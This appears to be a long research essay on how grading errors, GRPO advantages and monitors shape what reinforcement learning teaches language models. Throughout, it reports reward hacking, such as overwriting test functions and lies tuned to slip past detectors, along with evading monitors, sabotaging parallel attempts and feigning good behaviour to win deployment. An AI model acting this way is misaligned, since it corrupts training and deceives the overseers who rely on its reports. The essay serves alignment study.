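Flattery doesn't affect automated tests, but they can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. A model has to add a feature so that new tests pass and old ones don't break. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

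An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents that could run the code, overseen by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

Some tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, so they failed working code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who audited the benchmark independently, describes tests that required exact class names. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the software agents did so in only 4.1%. In other tasks, the prompt left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

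SWE-bench Pro is an evaluation set, so these errors distorted published scores but did not directly change any model. But developers build training tasks from the same kind of material, as SWE-Universe does, and the cause OpenAI identifies would apply there too, since programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. If a developer trained on such a task, a correct patch that failed an overly strict test would become less likely (or stay as it was, under the basic rule with a reward of 0). The verdict and the record would fit, but the intended outcome would miss. Human approval would miss as well, because a reviewer would probably approve of the patch. When an incomplete patch passes, human approval misses only if the reviewer would notice what the tests did not check.

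### Which misses can a model anticipate?

Every miss lowers a target's fit by one episode, whatever caused it, but only some misses give a model a reason to act differently.

Take a logging fault that strikes at random and turns a success into a failure, or a failure into a success, with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $q$ be the chance that a patch achieves the intended outcome, and suppose that the tests are otherwise perfect and the software stores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average recorded reward is then

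$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a patch with a 90% chance of working earns 0.884 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.596. The fault narrows the gap between them, but the better patch still earns more. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, a reward-seeker and an outcome-seeker should choose the same patch. The fault therefore makes the intended outcome miss on some episodes, but it creates no *discriminating episodes*, which are episodes where pursuing one candidate target leads to different actions from pursuing another.

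A systematic error depends on something in the episode, such as the topic, the wording or the kind of solution. The wrong weekday in the calendar's test suite is an example, because an agent that has read the test file can predict the error and exploit it.

Human judgement contains both kinds. When members of Ziegler's team picked the best of four texts, two of them agreed only about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. Much of that disagreement may be ordinary indecision between similar texts. But when the team trained models to summarise articles and online posts, raters seem to have consistently rewarded summaries that copied sentences from the source, because copying was quick to check. On news articles the trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. Copying kept the summaries accurate,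 but the team concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality it wanted.

Raters' random mistakes mostly average out when a reward model learns from many comparisons. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer an honest correction to a flattering answer, and that a rater presses the wrong button one time in ten. The recorded preference for the correction falls to 74%, and its lead in score under the standard reward model shrinks from about 1.39 points to 1.05, but the correction still scores higher. If 60% of raters instead prefer flattery, more data will only make the reward model more likely to score flattery higher.

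Training then enlarges the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. In a simple case, a share $p$ of the original model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and each of these scores $g$ points more than a correction. After training with strength $k$, the share becomes

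$$\frac{p\,e^{kg}}{p\,e^{kg} + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 30% and $g$ is 1, the share rises to 54% at a strength of 1 and to 76% at a strength of 2. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, a strength of 1 raises the share to only 2.7%. If rater errors are equally common for both kinds of answer and leave no gap in reward, the share doesn't change. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

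A model can pick up a systematic error without understanding it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the origin of a habit in the company's models, which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality unintentionally tended to score answers with these words above other answers to the same problem. The model could acquire the habit without knowing anything about the reward signal, because the words appeared in its own answers and training could strengthen them directly. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied.

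The same is true of the reversed sign in the GPT-2 run. The model could not have predicted the bug on the first episode, but the bug had the same effect every time, so training could fit the model to it.

Whether an error counts as random therefore depends partly on what information the model has. If a hidden test requires an unstated class name, the error looks random when the model has never seen the project, but a model that has memorised the project's code can supply the name.

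One proposed remedy is to use many different evaluators and hope that their biases cancel. Cotra accepts that this would make a model less sure what its evaluator wants and might lead it to manipulate people less often. However, the model could look for clues about who is grading it and guess that person's knowledge and politics. Some biases are also too widespread for a mix of evaluators to remove, such as Cotra's example of being swayed by flattery.

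The table covers only the episodes that each error affects. The two rows on coding tests assume that developers use such tasks for training.

| Case | Recorded reward | Verdict | Human approval | Intended outcome | Can a model anticipate the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random logging fault | Fits | Misses | Misses | Misses | No |
| Reversed sign in the GPT-2 run | Fits | Misses | Misses | Misses | Yes, once training has repeated it |
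| Copied summaries | Fits | Fits | Raters' approval fits, the researchers' misses | Partly misses | Yes |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Fits | Fits | Users' approval fits, OpenAI's later view misses | Misses | Yes |
| Persuasive wrong answers about stories | Fits | Fits | Often fits | Misses | Yes |
| Goblin metaphors | Fits | Fits | Misses | Misses | Yes |
| Strict test fails a correct patch | Fits | Fits | Misses | Misses | Only if it can guess or recall what the test demands |
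| Weak test passes an incomplete patch | Fits | Fits | Misses if a reviewer would notice | Misses | Often, if it can tell what the test leaves out |

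## Is the recorded reward really the signal closest to reinforcement?

The 1,000-episode example used the basic rule, which multiplies the gradient by the recorded reward alone. Many language model developers now use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) instead. Under GRPO, a recorded reward of 1 can reinforce an answer strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on how other answers to the same prompt scored.

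### Eight attempts at one bug

In GRPO the model answers each prompt several times, and the grader scores every answer. The software then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which replaces the recorded reward as the multiplier in the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the recorded reward of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are.

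Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the calendar bug. Five pass and earn 1, and three fail and earn 0. The average reward μ is 0.625, and for rewards of 1 and 0 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, about 0.484. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each failure about −1.29. Under the basic rule, a recorded 0 left the model unchanged, but here each failure has more weight in the update than each success. Recording +1 and −1, or 1.5 and 0, would give the same advantages.

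If only one of the eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each of them gets +0.38. If all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and no attempt is reinforced. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, and *ExTra* (2026) notes that standard GRPO sets the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it.

With graded rewards, training can even make a high-scoring answer less likely and a low-scoring one more likely. An answer that scores 0.9 while the other seven score 1.0 has an advantage of −2.65, whereas one that scores 0.1 while the other seven score 0 has an advantage of +2.65.

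The same is true of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that inspired GRPO. PPO compares the reward with a second network's estimate of the reward the model would get. If that estimate is 0.9, a final reward of 1 leaves an advantage of only about 0.1.

### How often does a full reward do nothing?

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 and about 43% when $p$ is 0.9. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with records of how often a small Llama model solved each one in 64 attempts. They found that about 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. The model always or never solved 11.2% of the problems, and on those a larger group would not help.

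That estimate describes a fixed model, but many groups are also unanimous during training. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers in one run. Of these, 69% were unanimous, usually because every answer was wrong.

When all the attempts in a group deserve the same reward, a grading error can also produce the entire update. Suppose all eight calendar patches work, but a logging fault records one of them as a 0. Without the fault, there would have been no update. With it, the software pushes that patch down with −2.65 and each of the others up with +0.38. As before, random errors tend to cancel over many groups and systematic ones add up. But once the model exploits a weak test in all eight attempts, they all earn 1 and the exploit gets no further reinforcement.

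### What the variants do with unanimous groups

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division by the standard deviation because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, as does the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model. Without it, the advantages in the first example become +0.375 and −0.625, and unanimous groups still get zero.

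*DAPO* (2025) describes a system that discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. In its experiments, adding this step raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Verma still recommends the method for maths in late 2026, although it generates answers that training never uses.

Other variants let unanimous groups affect training. Nie and colleagues replace the advantage with $2R - 1$, so every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1, however the rest of the group scored. With four answers per group, this "Sign" rule reached 73.8% on a set of school maths problems, against 28.4% for group-relative training. With eight, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%. Under Sign, the recorded reward alone again determines whether an answer is reinforced. Whether a perfect score always reinforces an answer therefore depends on which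 algorithm developers choose.

| Method | Five of eight correct | All eight correct | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.77 and −1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO without the division | +0.375 and −0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO | +0.77 and −1.29 | Group replaced | Group replaced |
| Sign | +1 and −1 | +1 | −1 |

Some methods use information that the reward doesn't contain. RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes, assigns advantages to the words in a unanimous group based on how uncertain the model was when it chose them. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) objects that uncertainty doesn't show whether a step was right, so RL-ZVP may reinforce confused reasoning. LENS penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it, according to *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

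*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) departs furthest from the basic rule. When all of the model's own answers fail, its method also trains the model on correct answers from a stronger "teacher" model, which amounts to giving every token the teacher wrote an advantage of 1. The recorded failures determine when this happens, but they don't provide the text that becomes more likely or the judgement that it is correct.

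### Clipping and the penalty for drift

Even the advantage doesn't determine how far a probability moves. The software usually takes several update steps on the same batch of answers, and *clipping* limits how much those steps can change the model. With the common setting of 0.2, a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%. In *DAPO*'s example, a token that started at 1% gets no further push beyond 1.2%, while one that started at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which no probability can reach. DAPO raises the upper setting to 0.28 to give rare tokens more room. DeepSeek-V3.2's training also ignores answers with negative advantages if the model has changed too much since it wrote them.

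Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting away from the model it started as. The GPT-2 project described earlier put this penalty inside the reward, so the stored number could include it. Lambert notes that standard GRPO puts it in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, where it acts separately from the reward. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) combines all these parts into a single weight for each token:

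$$W = I\,\rho\,A - \beta\,\psi$$

The switch $I$ is 0 if clipping has blocked the push and 1 otherwise. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, $A$ is the advantage, $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, and $\psi$ is that penalty's pull on this token.

In a unanimous group, $A$ is zero, which leaves only the drift penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds that the penalty dominates updates on such groups. If earlier training has made an answer much more common than it was at the start, the penalty can make that answer less likely immediately after it earned a perfect score. Not all training has this effect. DAPO drops the penalty, and DeepSeek's team found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

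### The amended claim

Under GRPO, then, it is false that the recorded reward fits every episode. A perfect score in a unanimous group is followed by no reinforcement, and a fairly high score in a strong group by negative reinforcement. What survives is a claim about the group. Let $\tau_{1:G}$ and $R_{1:G}$ stand for the texts and recorded rewards of all $G$ attempts, let $V$, $H$ and $O$ cover the same attempts, and hold fixed the weights of the current model and of the earlier versions that clipping and the drift penalty use. For the prompt's contribution to the update,

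$$P(\Delta\theta \mid \tau_{1:G}, R_{1:G}, V, H, O) = P(\Delta\theta \mid \tau_{1:G}, R_{1:G})$$

The verdict, human approval and the intended outcome can still affect the weights only through recorded rewards. Training on a teacher's answers is an exception, because someone's judgement of those answers can also affect the weights.

For rewards of 1 and 0, the amendment hardly affects the comparison between targets. If a group contains both rewards, every 1 is above the average and every 0 is below it, so the advantage is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. If all the rewards in a group are the same, nothing is reinforced, so the episode can't favour one target over another.

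A model that wanted a high advantage would usually act the same way as one that wanted a high reward. Bay and Yearick show that an answer's reward minus the group average equals $(G-1)/G$ times its lead over the average of the *other* answers. In a group of eight, raising one answer's reward by 1 therefore raises this difference by 7/8. An answer normally can't affect the other seven, so the best way to get a high advantage is to get a high reward. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but it still favours more success on every prompt.

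Reward and advantage can favour different actions if one attempt can interfere with the others. Suppose all eight calendar attempts use the same test server and would all pass. An agent that crashes the server for the other seven still earns 1, but its advantage rises from 0 to +2.65. An advantage-seeker therefore gains from the sabotage, while a reward-seeker does not. In *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Mallen (2026) calls the advantage-seeker a "zero-sum reward seeker" and points out that GRPO would reinforce such sabotage.

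### Where does the regress stop?

If the advantage fits training better than the reward does, another target may fit better still. Clipping can stop a positive advantage from making an episode's actions more likely, and the drift penalty can outweigh it. The next candidate is the weight update itself, or more exactly, having the episode's actions made more likely. That target fits every episode by definition, under any algorithm, so no other target could fit better.

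A model's continued influence comes later in the same chain, because developers test several saved versions after training and decide which to release. A version that earned every reward by tampering may have been strongly reinforced and still never reach a user. Adding the aim of being chosen to a model's goal does not make that goal fit the training episodes better, but it can affect which model people end up using.

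Mallen uses the term *fitness-seekers* for models that want this influence or something just before it in the chain of causes, and describes three main kinds.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* is the familiar reward-seeker. If a bug let it overwrite the number the algorithm uses, it would do so, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score. Mallen defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, which need not be a single transcript. If developers train a model to confess to cheating and reward the confession separately, the confession is a new episode, so the model has no reason to protect its earlier work.

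A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about how strongly training reinforces its present action. In the simplest algorithms this depends on the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

(Here $G_t$ is the return at step $t$, not the group size, and $r_t$ is the reward at that step.) Language models usually get one reward at the end, which is credited to every action, so a return-on-the-action seeker behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. But if an overseer rates every edit separately and training reinforces each edit according to its own rating, the return-on-the-action seeker will make an edit that looks excellent but leaves a mess for the next one, which a model that cared about the whole episode would avoid. Mallen thinks the narrower goal may be somewhat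 safer, since a single action is rarely enough to seize control of anything, but doesn't count much on collusion between actions being difficult.

A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the model that does the work after training, and will give up reward to get there. Clipping could favour such a goal even during training. Suppose one action always returns 1, another has a 10% chance of returning 15 and otherwise returns nothing, and clipping gives any return above 2 the same effect as a return of 2. The gamble has the higher expected return, 1.5, but an expected effect of only 0.2. A model that pursues return takes the gamble, while one that pursues influence takes the certain 1. Mallen concedes that the return-seeking model might instead learn to ignore very large returns.

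The differences are clearest in what Mallen calls an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training in an isolated container, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it. A deployment influence seeker should decline and keep looking well behaved. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Mallen doubts that it would by default. Training against bad results is also risky, because it may remove the models that take the offer and leave those that behave well in order to survive the test.

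Mallen describes these as idealised cases with blurred boundaries and says it is far from certain that training will produce any of them. Models that seek influence to serve a long-term plan are a separate category, discussed in a later section.

### Does the amendment harm the argument?

Treating the advantage, rather than the recorded reward, as the signal closest to reinforcement does little to support the idea that a model learns to pursue the intended outcome. The software computes advantages from recorded rewards, so a faulty test that corrupts the record generally corrupts the advantage too. A developer who worried that training might favour a reward-seeker over an outcome-seeker has the same reason to worry about a model that seeks reinforcement.

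The recorded reward, however, is no longer the signal that fits best. If better fit makes a goal more likely, as the sixth step of the argument holds, a model trained with GRPO should be more likely to learn to pursue a high advantage than a high reward, and more likely again to pursue a large update. Yet the model is never shown the other seven answers, the group average or the clipping limit. If "score well on this task" seems a more natural goal for it to learn, that judgment relies on something besides fit, such as simplicity or what the model can represent. Mallen allows for this by counting models as reward-seekers if they pursue something very close to the reward, including "performing well according to the training criteria". That broader prediction is compatible with GRPO, but it does not depend on a perfect match with any one number.

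## What changes when evaluation errors are caught?

When developers fix grading errors, they bring the recorded reward closer to the outcome they intended. If a broken calendar patch passes a weak test and nobody notices, the recorded reward fits that episode but the intended outcome doesn't. If an auditor notices in time, the software stores a −1 instead of a 1, training makes the patch less likely, and both targets fit the episode.

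An episode with an unnoticed evaluation error fits the recorded reward but not the intended outcome. Correcting the error changes the record to match the outcome, so the episode then fits both. Auditing can therefore make the intended outcome fit the training episodes as well as the recorded reward does, but never better, because the recorded reward fits every episode by definition.

### Auditing the thousand episodes

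In the 1,000-episode example, the intended outcome didn't match the recorded reward in 32 episodes, because of two logging faults and 30 test errors. Suppose auditors check the episodes before the algorithm uses them. They catch both logging faults and 22 of the test errors, and correct those 24 recorded rewards.

| Candidate target | Matches without the audit | Matches with the audit |
|---|---|---|
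| Recorded reward | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test suite's verdict | 998 | 978 |
| Intended outcome | 968 | 992 |

If $N$ episodes contain $m$ errors and the auditors catch a share $c$ of them, the intended outcome fits $N - (1-c)m$ episodes. With 1,000 episodes, 32 errors and 75% of them caught, that is 1,000 − 0.25 × 32 = 992. On the earlier scale, the hypothesis that the updates follow the intended outcome requires about 67 bits instead of 204.

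The test suite's verdict now matches the recorded reward in fewer episodes, because the auditors overruled the tests in 22 of them. If a model had begun to aim at passing the tests, whatever they checked, training would now work against that aim in those 22 episodes. The goal of satisfying the tests and the auditors together would still fit all 1,000 episodes.

The audit also helps the intended outcome, even though the record's score doesn't change. It leaves at most eight episodes in which a reward-seeker could have gained by acting differently from an outcome-seeker. Cotra accepts in the *Appendices* that if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing to the graders, a model might end up honest because telling the truth is easier. But Cotra expects the gap in reward to remain large, because people have large blind spots. How much a model can learn from eight episodes in a thousand is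 a separate question.

### What the eight survivors have in common

Those eight errors are not a random sample, because they are the ones the auditors could not see. Suppose all eight are patches that give wrong weekdays for dates after 2100, which neither the tests nor the auditors ever try. A model can then do less work on those dates and still get a reward of 1 every time.

Auditors who recognise every error but have time to check only three-quarters of the episodes, chosen by lottery, would also leave about eight errors, so the outcome's fit would again be about 992. But nothing in an episode would show whether the auditors would check it. A bad patch that passes the tests would earn −1 three times out of four and +1 the rest of the time, an average of −0.5. Although the outcome fits equally well under both audits, only the one with a blind spot leaves a kind of bad work that earns a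 positive reward on average.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares the two kinds of error in training. A small language model solved programming problems but could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. The model received a penalty when a program called a *monitor* flagged suspected cheating. Some monitors were artificial and made mistakes at random. The others were a probe, which checks the model's internal activity for signs of cheating, and a second language model that read the answers.

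Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The artificial monitors made random mistakes, which gave the model no pattern to learn, while the real ones had weaknesses it could exploit. Under the language-model judge, for example, cheating answers more often included reassuring explanations and printed test results. Other judges that played no part in training also became less accurate on the model's answers, so a second auditor may not help much if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

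Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, deliberately built a blind spot into the monitor. Their model had to combine given integers, using each once, to reach a target. It returned a solution and a function to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed, by deleting the check that each integer appeared only once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every test that always passed but none of the other cheats.

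With no penalty, the model learned to cheat on most attempts by returning tests that always passed. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped doing this completely and instead deleted the check on the integers in about 26% of attempts. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of cheats and subtracts a penalty $P$ from each one it catches. A cheat then earns $1 - cP$ on average. If the monitor catches three-quarters of cheats at random, any $P$ above about 1.33 makes cheating worse than honest failure. But if the monitor never catches a particular kind of cheating, $c$ is zero for that kind, and it still earns 1 however large $P$ is.

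Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which they knew penalties would fail, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice. The errors that survive in real training may also have less in common than those in their study. If the eight errors in our example had eight different causes, a model would have to learn each one separately, unless it understood the auditors well enough to see what linked the errors.

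### How many lies must a detector catch?

The asymmetry gives a model an incentive to hide its errors, but the incentive can be too weak to determine what the model learns. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) assigned a reward of +2 to a lie that their detector missed, +1 to a true answer and −1 to a lie that it caught. These values represented raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless someone points it out. They used about 65,000 training examples, each with one true answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt.

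If the detector catches a share $c$ of lies, a lie chosen at random earns

$$2(1-c) - c = 2 - 3c$$

on average, which is less than the truth earns as soon as $c$ exceeds one third. Yet models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With a detector that caught 57%, one model lied in 93% of its answers, although a random lie would have earned only about 0.29. It had learned to tell lies of the kind that the detector missed.

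When the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, training usually produced honest models, even though an undetected lie still had the highest assigned reward. Cundy and Gleave think this happened because the reward model, which was trained on the labelled answers, seems not to have learned to score the few undetected lies highly. If so, it scored them much like the lies the detector had caught, and the recorded reward no longer favoured them.

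Two other changes led to honesty. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model kept the trained model truthful even with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. Direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of answers, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. This method gives the model less opportunity to try different lies and find the ones that work. All these results come from one dataset and from models that earlier training had already made fairly honest.

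### Corrections that come after the update

Both the audit and the penalties changed the reward before the algorithm used it. In practice, developers may discover an error weeks later, after the algorithm has reinforced the episode.

If the auditors make their 24 corrections only after training has finished, the weights stay as they were, and the intended outcome still fits only 968 episodes. The edited log fits 976, because it shows the opposite of what the algorithm reinforced on the other 24. The number the algorithm read still fits every episode, but the log no longer contains it for those 24.

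A late correction affects the model only if developers train again. They can return to a version saved before the error and repeat the training with the corrected number, which has the same effect as an early audit. Or they can give the current model a further update with the corrected number. In the toy case from the beginning, a mistaken +1 raised the probability of rewriting the leap-year function from 0.20 to about 0.27. A later update with −1 only roughly undoes this, bringing the probability back to about 0.21, whereas a −1 in the first place would have lowered it to about 0.14. Before the correction, the mistaken reward may also have led to more episodes of the same kind, each with its own update. Cotra likewise doubts that punishing a model after it has benefited from tampering would always reverse the inclination behind it.

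### Does punishment change the goal or only the target date?

Suppose Magma, the company in Cotra's scenario, discovers that Alex lied to an evaluator or exploited a security hole. The researchers replace the rewards for those episodes with large negative numbers, then search for similar cases and punish those too. Cotra expects Alex to learn to avoid such actions only when people might plausibly find out and go back to change the reward. Alex would still be trying to maximise reward, now in the sense of the number that remains after all revisions.

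The final number fits training perfectly only if the revisions come before the updates, or if Magma repeats the affected training from an earlier version of the model. If the original updates stay in place, the final number differs from the reward used in training on every episode the researchers revised. Cotra's prediction can still hold in that case, because a capable reward-seeker could work out that Magma revises its records. Cotra adds that even an Alex with a very different long-term goal might care about the final number, since a high reward makes future models more likely to resemble Alex.

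But the prediction is about whether punishment would remove the motive of a model that already wants reward. If a model has no settled motive, the same corrections could help give it the intended one.

Byrnes makes a related argument in *Reward Function Design* about which motive a model would learn in the first place. If developers punish lying and stealing, their feedback looks the same as "negative reward for getting caught lying and stealing". Byrnes expects a model to learn to avoid getting caught, because some misbehaviour will escape notice and earn reward. The argument concerns rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its effects. It is mainly about a future AI that learns somewhat as the brain does, but Byrnes thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

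The rules "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" agree whenever a model tells the truth and earns a reward, or lies and gets caught. They differ only when a lie succeeds, because the algorithm then reinforces something the first rule forbids. So punishing lies doesn't by itself favour the second rule over the first, and if training contained no successful lies, both rules would fit equally well.

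### The case for a general norm

Children learn not to steal while they are still bad at it and adults usually catch them. Most grow up with a general aversion to theft and don't steal even when they know they could get away with it. Early corrections might work the same way on a model that is still too weak to deceive its graders. By the time it could deceive them, training might already have given it a similar aversion to deception.

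Cotra finds this possibility unpersuasive for two reasons. First, doing well early in training might instead give the model some other inclination, such as curiosity or a dislike of sameness, and even a real aversion to tricks might not survive if training steadily rewarded deception. Second, unlike a child, the model will have read a great deal about the world, and perhaps about its own training, before reinforcement learning begins, so it might settle on maximising reward almost at once.

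The strength of the first reason depends on how many successful deceptions follow the early lessons. An audit as good as the one in the 1,000-episode example would leave few of them to weaken the norm.

In a thought experiment, Byrnes would let a speck of dust annoy a distant alien to prevent 100,000 HIV infections, but would not vaporise an inhabited planet to get a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, even if nobody would ever know. Byrnes attributes much of human morality to a reward that people feel when they imagine how others would see them. Even a secret act therefore has consequences for the person who does it, whereas a model that earns reward whenever it misbehaves without being caught has no such restraint.

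One could also try to protect a norm by stopping the updates before they erode it. Byrnes thinks ending this learning at a fixed time would be too crude, and that more selective limits would help with some failures but create others.

### Discarding faulty episodes

Developers can discard an episode that they catch instead of punishing it, so that the algorithm computes no update from it. If the auditors had discarded their 24 episodes, 976 would be left, and the intended outcome would fit 968 of them, or 99.2%, the same share as after correction. The eight undetected errors would be reinforced just as strongly.

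Discarding flagged episodes is also an exception to the claim that a grader's judgement can affect the weights only through the recorded reward. The auditor's flag directly determines whether an update takes place, whatever reward the software has recorded.

In six small test tasks, Ward and colleagues found that models ended up cheating almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect, whether flagged answers were discarded or penalised. In one task, a model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small bonus for words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged every such word except "indeed", and the model trained with penalties learned to say "indeed" consistently.

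Discarding flagged answers is not guaranteed to eliminate cheating, even when the flags are perfect. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier report on the task with the overwritten test function, found that 79% of answers cheated when nobody intervened. With a monitor that made no mistakes, penalties reduced this to about 0%, while discarding left 0.9%. The monitor flagged an answer only if its solution was wrong, so a model that overwrote the test and also solved the problem kept its reward. Training could therefore keep reinforcing test overwriting. Penalties discouraged it whenever the solution was wrong, but discarding did not. The difference is small, and each figure averages only three training runs.

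One advantage of discarding flagged answers over penalizing them is that a model loses less when it is caught. When Wong and colleagues discarded the answers a probe flagged, the model did not learn to fool the probe by changing its internal activity, whereas it did under penalties. It still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start.

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT. It leaves the reward unchanged but lets flagged episodes update only a removable part of the network, which the developers delete after training. In the number game, all kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero. One likely reason is that the complete model was already earning full reward from the cheat the monitor could detect, so it gained little by finding another. However, deleting part of the network sometimes removes useful skills too.

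### Could ordinary checks remove what is left?

People could recognise many of the errors described so far once they looked. Someone can check a wrong weekday against a printed calendar, and OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days. If most undetected errors are of this kind, developers could remove them with better tests, more careful reviewers or another model trained to spot bad behaviour. These checks only have to be good enough that the model can't find a reliable way round them.

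Wong and colleagues provide some support for this view. They improved their monitors for two other tasks, one in which a model could agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis and one in which it could pad biographies with invented facts. In the medical task, a more sensitive setting, easier training problems and a stronger judge reduced cheating to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge also suppressed invented facts in the biographies, but the improved probe did little to reduce them.

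Cotra considers a more systematic way to stay ahead of the model, in which Alex answers questions from people who believe that the Earth is flat, while people who know better decide its reward. After many such exercises, with better-informed evaluators each time, Alex might learn that honesty is always the safe choice. Cotra objects that the sequence has to end somewhere. Alex could learn to behave as if the best evaluators Magma can provide were always watching, and exploit only the mistakes that even they would make. If the medieval Church had trained Alex with its most brilliant scholars as judges, honesty would still not always have earned the most reward.

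Staged temptations have a similar limit. Magma could give Alex an apparent chance to break into the website where evaluators enter their scores, then punish it if it tries and reward it if it refrains or asks a person first. This would probably make Alex more careful, because any opportunity might be a trap. But a model that had discovered a hardware flaw that its developers didn't know about could be fairly sure they hadn't planted it.

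Much therefore depends on whether the people and programs checking the model can keep up with it. Today they often can, at least after the fact. Cotra's scenario concerns systems that understand things nobody else does. Experiments with small models and known loopholes provide little evidence about such systems.

Training against a check can also make the check less informative. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* warns that if a monitor catches a model misbehaving 5% of the time, training the model against that monitor could hide the problem instead of solving it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes the same point about human supervisors, who may be unable to tell whether a model has improved or is misbehaving more subtly. It cites digital organisms that evolved to suppress an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

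### Telling a norm from caution

We would expect the rate of detected misbehaviour to fall whether a model has learned a norm or has learned to avoid getting caught. To distinguish the two, researchers need to give the model opportunities to misbehave that differ only in the chance of getting caught. They also need a method, not used in training, for finding out what the model did. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping such a check for this reason.

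Suppose we truthfully tell a coding agent in its prompt, on some tasks, that reviewers will read every line of its code and, on others, that nobody will read the code before the reward is final. If it cheats on 2% of tasks in both cases, that would suggest a norm against cheating, or at least a habit that doesn't depend on observation. If it cheats on 2% of the reviewed tasks and 40% of the others, caution about getting caught would be the better explanation. The test has to include kinds of cheating that training never punished, since a model may have learned to avoid a few particular tricks without learning anything more general.

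The number game shows why such an experiment is necessary. The model switched from replacing the test to deleting one of its checks, so it was not following a general norm against cheating. But it may not have been deliberately avoiding detection either. The penalty made the first cheat less likely and the reward made the second more likely, which could have produced the switch even if the model had no notion of a monitor. If researchers had changed what the model believed about the monitor and the model's behaviour had changed as a result, that would have been evidence of caution.

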